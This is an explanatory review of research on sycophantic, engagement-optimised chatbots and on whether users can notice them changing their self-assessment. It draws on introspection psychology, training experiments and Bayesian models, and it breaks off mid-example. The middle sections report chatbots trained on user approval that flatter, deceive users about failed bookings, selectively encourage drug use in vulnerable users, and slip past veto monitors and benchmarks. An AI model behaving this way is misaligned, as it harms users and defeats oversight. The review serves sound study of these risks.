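# Whether users can detect how engagement-optimised AI influences their view of themselves

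## What it means to detect an AI's influence on yourself

Chatbots built on large language models (AI systems that learn to write replies from large amounts of text) now advise people about their work, health and relationships. The companies that run them have commercial reasons to make the advice pleasant. Pleasant advice can change how people see themselves. It is an open question whether they can tell when this has happened, and the answer depends largely on what "tell" means.

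Suppose a woman cancels a weekend away with a friend the night before because she is tired. The friend, who had paid for the room, stops answering her messages. The woman suspects she owes an apology. She describes the quarrel to a chatbot, which replies that looking after her own energy was reasonable and that a good friend would understand. Ten minutes later she is fairly sure she did nothing wrong, and she does not write to the friend. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on conversations much like this one. People who talked to a flattering chatbot came away more certain that they were right than people who talked to one that did not flatter.

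Engagement optimisation means training or selecting an AI system by signals of use or approval, such as thumbs-up ratings, session length or return visits. If a company keeps whichever version of its chatbot users rate highest, and users give their best ratings to agreeable replies, the company will end up with an agreeable chatbot even if nobody intended it. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts warrant. Engagement optimisation can produce sycophancy, but sycophancy can also have other causes. Most experiments on people use a chatbot that researchers have instructed to flatter, and make the significant assumption that it can stand in for one that learned to flatter from its users' approval.

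The woman's chatbot approved of her without endorsing any false statement of fact. Cheng and colleagues call this social sycophancy, meaning validation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image, as distinct from agreement with a factual claim. A chatbot can flatter a user this way even while contradicting her. For example, if the woman writes that she thinks she behaved badly, the chatbot might answer that she did what was right for her. Social sycophancy is also harder to identify in a single reply, since a quarrel between friends has no established correct answer to compare the reply with.

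The woman's self-assessment changed, meaning her judgement of her own traits, performance, knowledge or conduct. More specifically, the change was in her self-perceived rightness, which is how far she judges her own behaviour in the conflict to have been right. Her sense of control is separate. It is her feeling that her choices and actions are her own, and it may differ from the control she actually has. She probably feels that she alone decided not to write to the friend.

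### Noticing, recognising influence and resisting

"Detecting" the chatbot's influence could mean at least three things. The least demanding is noticing that the system flatters, steers or takes sides. This is a judgement about the chatbot, and the woman could make it just as well by reading a stranger's conversation.

A user recognises an AI's influence when she sees that it has changed her judgement. For example, if she was inclined to apologise to someone before a chatbot flattered her out of it, she has to remember that inclination and attribute the change to the chatbot, when it could just as easily have come from thinking the matter over. She resists the influence if the flattery doesn't change her judgement, whatever she knows about how she reached it.

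Suppose the woman is fairly sharp. She rolls her eyes at the compliments, and that evening she tells her sister that the chatbot is a bit creepy, but that she had already worked out for herself that she was in the right. She has noticed the flattery but not recognised its influence, since she misremembers what she thought beforehand. She has not resisted that influence either, since she still hasn't messaged her friend. Noticing the flattery may even persuade her that she is immune to it.

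People can also resist an AI's influence without noticing it. A man may believe every compliment it gives him and still apologise because his mother brought him up to. Someone else may know that praise has inflated his opinion of himself but be unable to return to his earlier, more modest view. Evidence that users can spot a flattering chatbot therefore doesn't show that they are safe from its influence. Researchers can ask participants what they thought the AI was doing (an awareness probe, if asked before participants learn the study's purpose), but the answers mainly show whether participants noticed the influence.

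### Why people's own reports are a doubtful guide

Asking the woman is the simplest way to find out whether the chatbot changed her mind, but her answer may be unreliable. The classic case for doubting such answers comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one of its studies, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They favoured the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when the interviewer raised it, virtually all denied that it had mattered.

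Nisbett and Wilson explained this by arguing that people asked for their reasons rely on an everyday theory of what causes such judgements, rather than on introspection, and being on the right is not an everyday reason for liking stockings. On this account, people should identify an influence correctly when it is conspicuous and a plausible cause of their response. A chatbot's flattery is often conspicuous, but it is less clear whether users find it a plausible cause. To the woman, the good reasons for thinking she was right are a much more plausible cause, and the chatbot supplied several of them.

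People can also report influences that did not occur. Nisbett and Wilson had students read a passage from a John Updike novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. Of those who read the description, 86% said it had increased the passage's emotional impact, but removing it made no detectable difference to that impact. A user who says a chatbot swayed her could also be mistaken.

It is also hard to tell which individuals an influence has affected. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name, for instance, a detergent. The word pairs doubled the average frequency of the expected answers (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%, but almost no one volunteered them as a reason. Yet roughly half of the students who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway, and those students were correct to deny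 the influence. The data do not show which students they were. Likewise, the woman might have talked herself out of the apology without any help. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies do not show that people could never report such causes accurately.

Choice blindness experiments avoid the problem of the individual case. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had turned down, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants caught 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers included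 swaps that participants claimed in a later interview to have noticed. When they missed a swap, participants explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations of real choices.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards gave evidence against the possibility that participants had noticed the swap but were too polite to say so. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea. Tasters detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when cinnamon-apple jam was replaced with bitter grapefruit. These experiments concern trivial preferences, and people may keep better track of what they think about a quarrel with a friend. They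 also test a switched outcome rather than gradual persuasion. But they do establish that people can explain a choice fluently and sincerely and still be wrong about their reasons for it.

People are also worse at seeing bias in themselves than in others, a pattern psychologists call the bias blind spot. *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) describes an experiment that comes close to the situation of a flattered user. Pairs of unacquainted Stanford students took a sham test of "social intelligence". The researchers randomly gave one student in each pair a score in the 80th percentile and the other a score in the 30th. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the high scorer thought the test more valid than the low scorer did. The researchers then described this self-serving tendency to the students and asked how much each person's score had influenced that person's view of the test. The sample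 was small, but on a seven-point scale the high scorers in those 15 pairs rated the influence on themselves at 3.67 and on their partners at 5.00, while the low scorers saw almost no difference between themselves and their partners.

In another of their studies, telling people about the bias did little to help them see it in themselves. Of 91 students, 79 rated themselves better than the average Stanford student across six traits. They then read about the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above average. Only 24% of the 79 admitted that they had rated themselves too favourably. Pronin (2007) attributes the blind spot partly to the weight that people give to introspection. They search their thoughts for signs of bias, and since bias mostly operates outside awareness, they find none and conclude that they are unbiased. Consistent with this, students did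 not claim to be better than their classmates when Pronin and colleagues asked about procrastination and fear of public speaking. People cannot overlook these in themselves as they can a slightly inflated opinion of their own conduct.

In persuasion, the corresponding pattern is the third-person effect. Davison (1983), in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*, proposed that most people exposed to a persuasive message in the mass media think it affects others more than themselves. His illustrations include two American surveys from 1945, which Monck reproduces in *The Third Person Effect*. Nearly four in five respondents said that the mass killings of Jews in Europe had not changed their own attitudes towards Jews in the United States, while over half of the respondents in one of the surveys expected other people's attitudes to change. Davison wondered whether people overestimate the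 effect on others or underestimate the effect on themselves. The gap alone doesn't show which, and only the underestimate would be a failure to detect influence. The woman with the chatbot, for example, might judge its effect on herself correctly and still overestimate its effect on other users.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) challenges the pessimism in this literature. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes in a table, and then reported how much each attribute had counted. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that a computer model inferred from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For the homes, 147 decision scientists had expected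 only 0.44. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, puts the typical figure in earlier work at 0.40 to 0.70. In the 2025 studies, observers who saw all of a person's choices and earned money for accuracy did worse than the person, so people seem to know something about their own choices that an observer cannot work out.

This is good evidence that people have some insight into their own reasons, but it transfers poorly to flattery. Morris and colleagues listed the attributes in a table and told participants beforehand to pay attention to how they were choosing. The warmth of a chatbot's reply is not presented so explicitly. They think it plausible that less explicit influences are harder to report, and they leave for future work whether people can report the effect of a subtle external cue.

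*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises another objection, arguing that the stockings study never tested introspection because the position of the stockings was a cause of the shoppers' decision process, not part of it. Even if this is right, it doesn't help the woman much. She may have an excellent view of her own deliberation, but she needs to know about something that caused it.

### Hidden influence, open persuasion and welcome encouragement

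Hidden influence is a change in belief, self-assessment or behaviour that a system causes and that the person changed does not recognise. Open persuasion can also be hidden influence in this sense, because a person can know that someone is arguing for a view and still not notice that their own view has changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman (1973) on the busing of schoolchildren to achieve racial integration. High school students who agreed with one another on the issue held a group discussion in which a well-prepared confederate of the experimenters argued openly and persistently against them. Most of the students who had favoured busing came out opposed. When the experimenters asked what they had originally thought, and warned that they would check the answers against an earlier questionnaire, these students recalled having been against busing all along.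 Students who had not taken part in the discussion remembered their old opinions accurately. The students who changed their minds had heard the arguments but did not recognise the change in themselves. The woman who tells her sister that she had already worked it out is making the same mistake.

Encouragement can be an influence that people recognise and want. A man who asks a chatbot for a pep talk before a job interview wants his opinion of himself to go up, knows what is supposed to raise it, and may be better off for it. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) studied a similarly open tool, an AI that rewrote people's accounts of their own thoughts in a more positive light while keeping the first person. Some participants rejected the rewrites. One objected that the AI knew nothing about them beyond the written text, and another regarded it as a stranger whose praise meant less than praise from people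 they trusted. These participants had certainly noticed what the AI was doing, but for the reasons above, their comments cannot establish whether it changed how they saw themselves anyway.

A change in self-assessment is also not always an error. The friend may have been unreasonable and the woman too hard on herself, in which case the chatbot's flattery led her to the correct view. Calling the new view mistaken requires a standard to compare it with. Test performance can be checked against the score, but for conduct in a quarrel the best available standard may be the judgment of disinterested people, who have their own prejudices and have usually heard only one side. Similarly, some of the Stanford students who insisted that they were better than average were presumably right.

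Detecting influence requires a different comparison, between what the woman thinks now and what she would have thought if the chatbot had not flattered her. She cannot know the latter, however honest and attentive she is. An experimenter can estimate it for a group, but not for any one person in it, by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that flatters or one that does not.

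## How training on user approval produces flattery: experiments on models

Chatbot developers usually begin with a model that can already follow instructions, then adjust it using people's judgements of its replies. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving every reply a score. They then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies more often. If raters favour validating replies even slightly, the reward model will tend to score those replies higher, and training the chatbot on these scores will make validation more common.

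### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics. Reward models usually assume that the odds of a rater preferring reply A to reply B are e^(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score. In an idealised version of the last step, the adjusted chatbot gives each reply with a probability proportional to

(original probability of the reply) × e^(βr)

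where β measures how hard the developers push for high scores.

Suppose the woman who cancelled on her friend writes to a chatbot that, before this training step, validates such users half the time and challenges them the other half. Raters prefer the validating reply in 60% of comparisons, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If β is 1, training multiplies the odds of a validating reply by 1.5, so she gets one 60% of the time. If β is 5, training multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times, so she gets one 88% of the time. If β is 10, she gets one 98% of the time, even if no rater strongly prefers flattery.

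The result depends on how often the chatbot validated such users before training. If it did so only 1% of the time, a β of 5 would raise this to just 7%. The result also depends on how strongly raters prefer one reply to another. They might prefer validation in most comparisons but prefer a few challenging replies so strongly that challenging replies have the higher average score. In that case, mild training will reduce flattery.

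To see how often scores favour agreement in practice, Shapira and his co-authors took factual questions on which the user leans towards a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidate replies grew, agreement became more common on the questions where scores favoured it and less common on the rest. All the questions had a right answer, so the figures may not apply to matters without one, such as quarrels between friends.

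Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that users who rate replies to their own messages will reward agreement more than independent raters do, because the users believe any misconceptions their messages contain. They did not test this, but if they are right, training on users' ratings should produce more flattery than training on hired raters' ratings.

### What raters prefer

The claim that human raters favour agreement comes largely from work at the AI company Anthropic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used a language model to label 15,000 pairs of replies from one of the company's datasets on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and tested which features predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Raters also favoured truthful replies, and the effect of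 agreement was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%.

The researchers also examined the reward model behind Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2. When a message stated a misconception, the reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with it above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

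Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. As Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning, it repeated users' mistakes more often and tailored its feedback on a piece of writing more to whether the user liked the piece. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier model, the replies repeated users' mistakes less often. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

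*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a more recent study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found only a modest preference for agreement, which varied across three datasets of human choices. Because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic, the researchers graded both how far each reply agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim deserved agreement. In Anthropic's dataset, the preferred reply was the more agreeable of the two in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies from competing models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries. Much of the preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it.

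The datasets differ on matters close to social sycophancy. When a user made a moral or interpersonal claim that the grader judged invalid, people preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's dataset, but preferred the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Community Alignment's annotators also tended to reject agreement with users' unsupported claims about themselves, by 7.7 points. Chatbot Arena's votes come from real users, so this is roughly what one would expect if users reward flattery more than hired raters do. But the datasets also differ in their questions and in what raters had to judge, and either difference could explain the gap.

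Developers can also replace human raters with a language model that grades replies against written criteria, which can also introduce flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write criteria for 20 attractive-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that they thought likely to cause trouble. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the criteria for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each set of criteria. The resulting models agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages on average, against 36.9% for models trained on criteria that favoured the opposite values. The gap widened at every checkpoint. When the researchers used 20 randomly chosen values instead, inappropriate agreement rose for some and fell for others.

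The largest effect in the study involved no training. Many chatbots receive a profile of the user together with the user's message. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The users were synthetic, so these figures measure how susceptible the models are, not how often users encounter the problem.

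### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots directly on the approval of the users they were talking to, although the users were simulated. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training, and put it in four kinds of situation:

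- In therapy-like conversations, the user describes a strong temptation, for example to take drugs or to steal.
- In booking conversations, the user asks for something like a flight, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it.
- In advice conversations, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- In political conversations, the user asks a question that gives away their own opinion.

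Another language model wrote about 128,000 openings for these conversations, and further models played the users and rated the replies. After each round, the researchers selected conversations with especially good or bad ratings (thumbs up or thumbs down) and trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the well-rated ones and fewer like the badly rated ones. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from ratings of single replies rather than comparisons between them. They then ran new conversations with the adjusted chatbot and repeated the process until ratings stopped improving.

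When every simulated user gave exploitable ratings, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and violence and offered tips. The booking chatbot told users that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk them out of travelling. The advice chatbot left out the drawbacks of whatever the user was considering, and users became much more likely to do it. The political chatbot agreed strongly with users' views, however extreme. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, developed similar behaviour.

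The first therapy experiment made the strong assumption that everyone who confides in a chatbot about drugs will reward it for encouraging them. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a mixed population, in which most users rewarded good advice and a minority rewarded encouragement. Background descriptions implied that the users in the minority were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions did not mark these users as gullible. Treating the two groups differently earns the highest ratings from both, so good ratings from the majority do not train the chatbot to stop exploiting the minority.

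Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety data into each round of training, had little effect on the therapy chatbot even when that data made up 75% of the total. The second used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but no version of it worked reliably. In the therapy and political settings, the veto removed most of the plainly harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which GPT-4o-mini was worse at recognising.

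These experiments show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but they do not show that it has done so in any product. The chatbots were much less capable than those people use today, and conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The researchers call the advice setting unrealistic because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience and rated the chatbot highly.

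### Why targeting is hard to detect

Existing tests mostly failed to detect what the chatbots had learned. On benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original, and the therapy chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference. Adding safety data improved the scores without making the therapy chatbot's behaviour much safer, so a developer relying on them could think the chatbot was safer than it was.

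Tests can miss this behaviour partly because of sampling. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of them. A test that simulates no vulnerable users will miss the behaviour however many conversations it includes. A judge model could catch the more blatant cases by reading the training conversations, but only the company has access to them.

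If the woman in the example has doubts, she might ask her sister to try the same chatbot. But with selective targeting, the sister may get sensible advice and report that nothing is wrong. Even without targeting, the woman's profile can by itself make replies more agreeable, and her sister's account would not contain it. The sister would learn more from reading the woman's own conversation. The users the chatbot targets are those who reward the behaviour, so they are presumably among the least likely to complain.

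When the researchers let a trained therapy chatbot write out hidden reasoning before it replied, the reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. It also quite often discussed manipulating the user for the user's own benefit. A developer who read this reasoning would get some warning, but the replies to users contained no such admission.

### Warmth as another route to flattery

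Flattery can also appear when developers use no approval signal. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies. On questions about medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

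Training in general does not explain the loss, because three of the models did about as well as the originals or better when trained in the same way on curt, emotionally neutral rewrites. The loss also did not show up on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics. The warm models matched the originals on these tests, except that the smallest model scored lower on the knowledge test.

A company that makes its chatbot warmer because customers like warmth may therefore also make it more sycophantic. The study also bears on whether a chatbot instructed to flatter can be used in place of one that learned to. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed three of the models to be warm instead of training them to be, accuracy tended to fall in a similar way, but the drop was smaller and less consistent. This suggests that instruction is a usable but imperfect substitute for training, at least for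 warmth.

### Real and simulated users compared

Williams and his co-authors used simulated users because an equivalent experiment on real people would have been very costly and possibly unethical. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how much this substitution matters. Kirk, Liu and colleagues trained two versions of a small chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B, on preferences that 1,500 people had expressed in 2023. They then brought back 530 of those people, from 52 countries, to talk to the trained versions and to versions without this training, without telling them which was which. They also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant.

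Training on real people's preferences increased sycophancy by half a point on a ten-point scale, as scored by a language model. Participants also tended to give sycophantic replies higher ratings, by 2.25 points out of 100 for each extra point of sycophancy when length and other traits were held constant. The increase for specific, tailored replies was about twice as large, so flattery was only part of what people liked.

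The simulated users' preferences among the chatbots closely matched people's overall, and they rewarded sycophancy about as much as people did. But they predicted individual participants' preferences poorly. When the simulated users held their own conversations, their favourite of the four chatbots matched the real participant's in 32% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance.

Simulated users also failed to reproduce how flattery develops over a conversation. With real people, a more sycophantic reply from the chatbot predicted a more sycophantic next message from the user, containing more praise, agreement or requests for validation. That message in turn predicted a more sycophantic reply. With simulated users, the chatbot's sycophancy still predicted the user's, but a more sycophantic message from the user predicted a less sycophantic reply. These are small statistical associations,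 but the difference between real and simulated users was clear.

The finding that approval rewards flattery therefore does not seem to depend on the users being simulated. The targeting result is less certain, because it depends on how particular kinds of people respond, which simulated users imitate least accurately. The experiments by Williams and his co-authors may also understate the problem, because their conversations were too short for flattery to build up. If flattery grows partly in response to a user's own messages, she may also find it harder to recognise that it comes from the chatbot.

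### Ratings, session length and return visits

Companies can optimise chatbots for ratings, conversation length or return visits, and the chatbot that does best on one measure may not do best on the others. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the chatbot participants said they preferred was the same as the one they favoured in their behaviour, such as how much they wrote to it, only about 30–39% of the time.

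The evidence that optimisation produces flattery is strongest for immediate ratings. Kirk's team showed it with ratings from real people, and Williams's team showed more extreme effects with simulated ones. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial product, Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji from the user, which happened with about 0.1% of replies. They then trained the chatbot on this score together with scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the version that gave them none. Its tone became more "positive and bubbly", and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Optimising too strongly for hearts also produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". But the researchers did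 not measure sycophancy, and a cheerful chatbot does not necessarily tell users that they are right. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is a clearer case of flattery in a real product.

So far, the claim that optimising for session length produces flattery rests on argument rather than experiment. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) worked with an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They trained a reward model on signals such as whether the user sent another message after a reply, and used it to choose the best of several candidate replies. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and user retention rose by more than 30%. The researchers did not record whether the chosen replies were more flattering, so people might have kept talking because of flattery or for another reason,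 such as better stories.

No published study appears to have trained a chatbot directly on return visits. Irvine and colleagues measured retention as an outcome, but they describe it as challenging and expensive to measure because the same users must stay with the same chatbot for days or weeks. Han and colleagues also warn that retention is difficult to model, and they chose hearts partly because they were associated with it. Users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Training on hearts may therefore indirectly train for return visits, but this correlation does not show that flattery brings people back.

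A company could also select for return visits without training on them, by testing each new version on a sample of users and releasing only the versions that bring more users back. This would favour flattery if flattery brings users back. But from each test the company learns only whether to release a version, so this method is likely to shape a chatbot much more slowly than training on millions of individual ratings.

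## Why even a careful reasoner can be misled: formal models

Training on approval can make a chatbot flatter its users. Researchers have used mathematical models of an ideal reasoner, usually a Bayesian, to study whether a user who thinks carefully can still reach the right conclusion from what such a chatbot tells her. A Bayesian gives each of her beliefs a probability. When she receives new evidence, she compares how likely that evidence would be if the belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false, and adjusts the probability accordingly. The comparison depends on where she thinks the evidence comes from, so if she is wrong about that, she can reason flawlessly and still become confident of something false.

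### What praise is worth

Suppose a man thinks there is an even chance that his business idea is good, and he asks a chatbot about it three times. He assumes the chatbot is impartial and would praise a good idea 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time (these figures are illustrative). Praise is then four times as likely if the idea is good, so each praising reply multiplies the odds that it is good by four. After three such replies, the odds are 64 to 1, a probability of about 0.985. If the chatbot actually praises everything, he would become just as confident about a terrible idea, even with correct arithmetic.

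Suppose he knows that the chatbot flatters. He might think that each reply has a separate 50% chance of being automatic praise and is otherwise impartial. Then a good idea gets praise 90% of the time and a bad one 60% of the time, so each praising reply multiplies the odds that his idea is good by only 1.5. Or he might think there is a 50% chance that the chatbot always flatters and a 50% chance that it never does.

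| What he believes about the chatbot | Probability that the idea is good after 3 praising replies | After 10 praising replies |
|---|---|---|
| It is impartial | 0.985 | over 0.999 |
| Each reply has a separate 50% chance of being automatic praise | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| It is always a flatterer or never one | 0.60 | 0.53 |

A user who discounts each reply separately still becomes confident, but more slowly. If he suspects that the chatbot may flatter all the time, a long run of praise mainly convinces him that it does. The probability he assigns to constant flattery rises from 50% to 79% after three replies and 95% after ten, and the praise becomes nearly worthless as evidence.

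But this suspicion protects him only against a chatbot that never criticises. If it praises the idea nine times and criticises it once, he concludes that it cannot be a flatterer, treats all ten replies as impartial, and becomes more than 99.9% sure that the idea is good. If he had discounted each reply separately, he would have been only about 91% sure. Knowing that a chatbot flatters therefore protects a user only if he also understands how it does so.

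### A model of delusional spiraling

The chatbot in this example praises the man whatever he thinks. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), the chatbot instead responds to the user's current opinion, which creates a feedback loop. "Delusional spiraling" is their term for people becoming dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs through long chatbot conversations.

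Their simulated user is unsure which of two claims is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. She starts at 50%, and the true answer is that they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
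3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it flatters, which means that it makes whichever claim would most raise the user's confidence in the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent the claim. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The chatbot only validates what she said last, without trying to lead her to either conclusion. A "naive" user assumes it is impartial, so each claim multiplies her odds by 60/40, or 1.5. Starting from 50%, she needs twelve more claims on one side than on the other to become 99% sure.

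Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate of flattery (π) and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim at any point. This was very rare with an impartial chatbot and significantly more common with one that flattered in 10% of its replies. With a chatbot that always flattered, it happened in half of the conversations. Such a chatbot gives the user no information about the real world, so she becomes certain of the false claim or its opposite depending on which opinion she happened to voice early on.

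Some of this harm comes from the invented claims alone. To separate their effect from that of the feedback loop, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It too produced false certainty, but less often than the flattering chatbot at every value of π above zero, so the feedback loop adds to the harm.

Even constant flattery misled only half of the simulated users, and the rate fell when users began with more confidence in the truth. Some accounts overstate this result. For example, United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes the spiral as "structurally guaranteed" however sceptical the user is at first.

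### A chatbot limited to true statements

To test whether stopping chatbots from inventing things would prevent delusion, Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that could report only true facts but could choose which one to report. Naive users became deluded less often than with a chatbot that could invent things, but still significantly more often than with an impartial one, even when only 10% of replies were flattering.

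Suppose a user in the model says that vaccines are dangerous. An impartial chatbot gives her a fact that supports this 40% of the time, so over many rounds she tends to drift back to the truth. A chatbot that always flatters can choose between two facts, and there is a 64% chance that at least one supports her. Most of what she hears then favours the false claim, and she tends to drift further from the truth although every statement is accurate. With these settings, a truthful chatbot has to flatter in more than about 42% of its replies to have this effect, while one that can invent claims has to flatter in only about 17%.

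No one knows how often real chatbots flatter in this sense. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of 50–70% for several leading models, but only as a rough guide, and the estimate comes from medical and mathematical questions.

### A user who knows about the flattery

The researchers also simulated an "informed" user, who knows the chatbot's rule exactly but not how often it flatters (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then updates her beliefs about π and vaccines together. If the replies follow her opinions too closely, she infers that π is high and gives the replies less weight.

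Simulated users who knew the chatbot might flatter them were much less likely to become deluded. PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* points out that the charts for these informed users need a scale that goes up to only 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive users. A chatbot that could invent claims still deluded informed users significantly more often than an impartial one when π, the rate of flattery, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, delusion declined because constant flattery is easy to detect. Informed users were more vulnerable to a chatbot limited to true statements, which raised delusion significantly above the baseline whenever π was 0.2 or more. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected facts leave fewer statistical traces than invented claims.

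A general property of Bayesian reasoning explains why these rates are so low. If a Bayesian starts at 50% and her model of her source is correct, the chance that she ever becomes 99% sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99. The informed user's model is correct except that she doesn't know π. The limit therefore applies to her on average across the values of π she considers possible, though her rate can exceed it for a particular value. The limit doesn't apply to the naive user, because her model of the chatbot is wrong.

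The paper's large effects therefore depend on the user believing that a flattering chatbot is impartial. The title is accurate because the naive user follows Bayes' rule, but she is an ideal reasoner only in that sense. Informed users still face a small risk, which the researchers note could matter across a billion users.

When the chatbot flatters most of the time, informed users learn to ignore it and stay close to 50% on whether vaccines are safe. They avoid being deluded, but they don't find out the answer.

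Real users know less than the informed user, because nobody tells them the exact rule by which a chatbot flatters. A warning that "this chatbot may flatter you" leaves them to guess the rule, like the man with the business idea. Only experiments can show how they interpret such a warning.

### Evidence chosen to fit the user's hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied the same problem with a simpler model and then tested it on people. In the model, a user tries to discover a rule from examples. She tells the chatbot her current hypothesis, and the chatbot produces a new example that fits it. She wrongly assumes that the example comes from the true rule.

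Suppose the true rule is "three even numbers" and a user has seen 2-4-6. She guesses "even numbers going up by two", and the chatbot offers 8-10-12. This fits both rules, but a Bayesian would treat it as powerful evidence for her guess. If the numbers run from 2 to 100, there are 125,000 possible triples of even numbers, and only 48 go up by two each time. A triple picked at random under her rule is therefore about 2,600 times as likely to be 8-10-12 as one picked at random under the true rule. Her inference would be sound if the chatbot had really picked the example at random.

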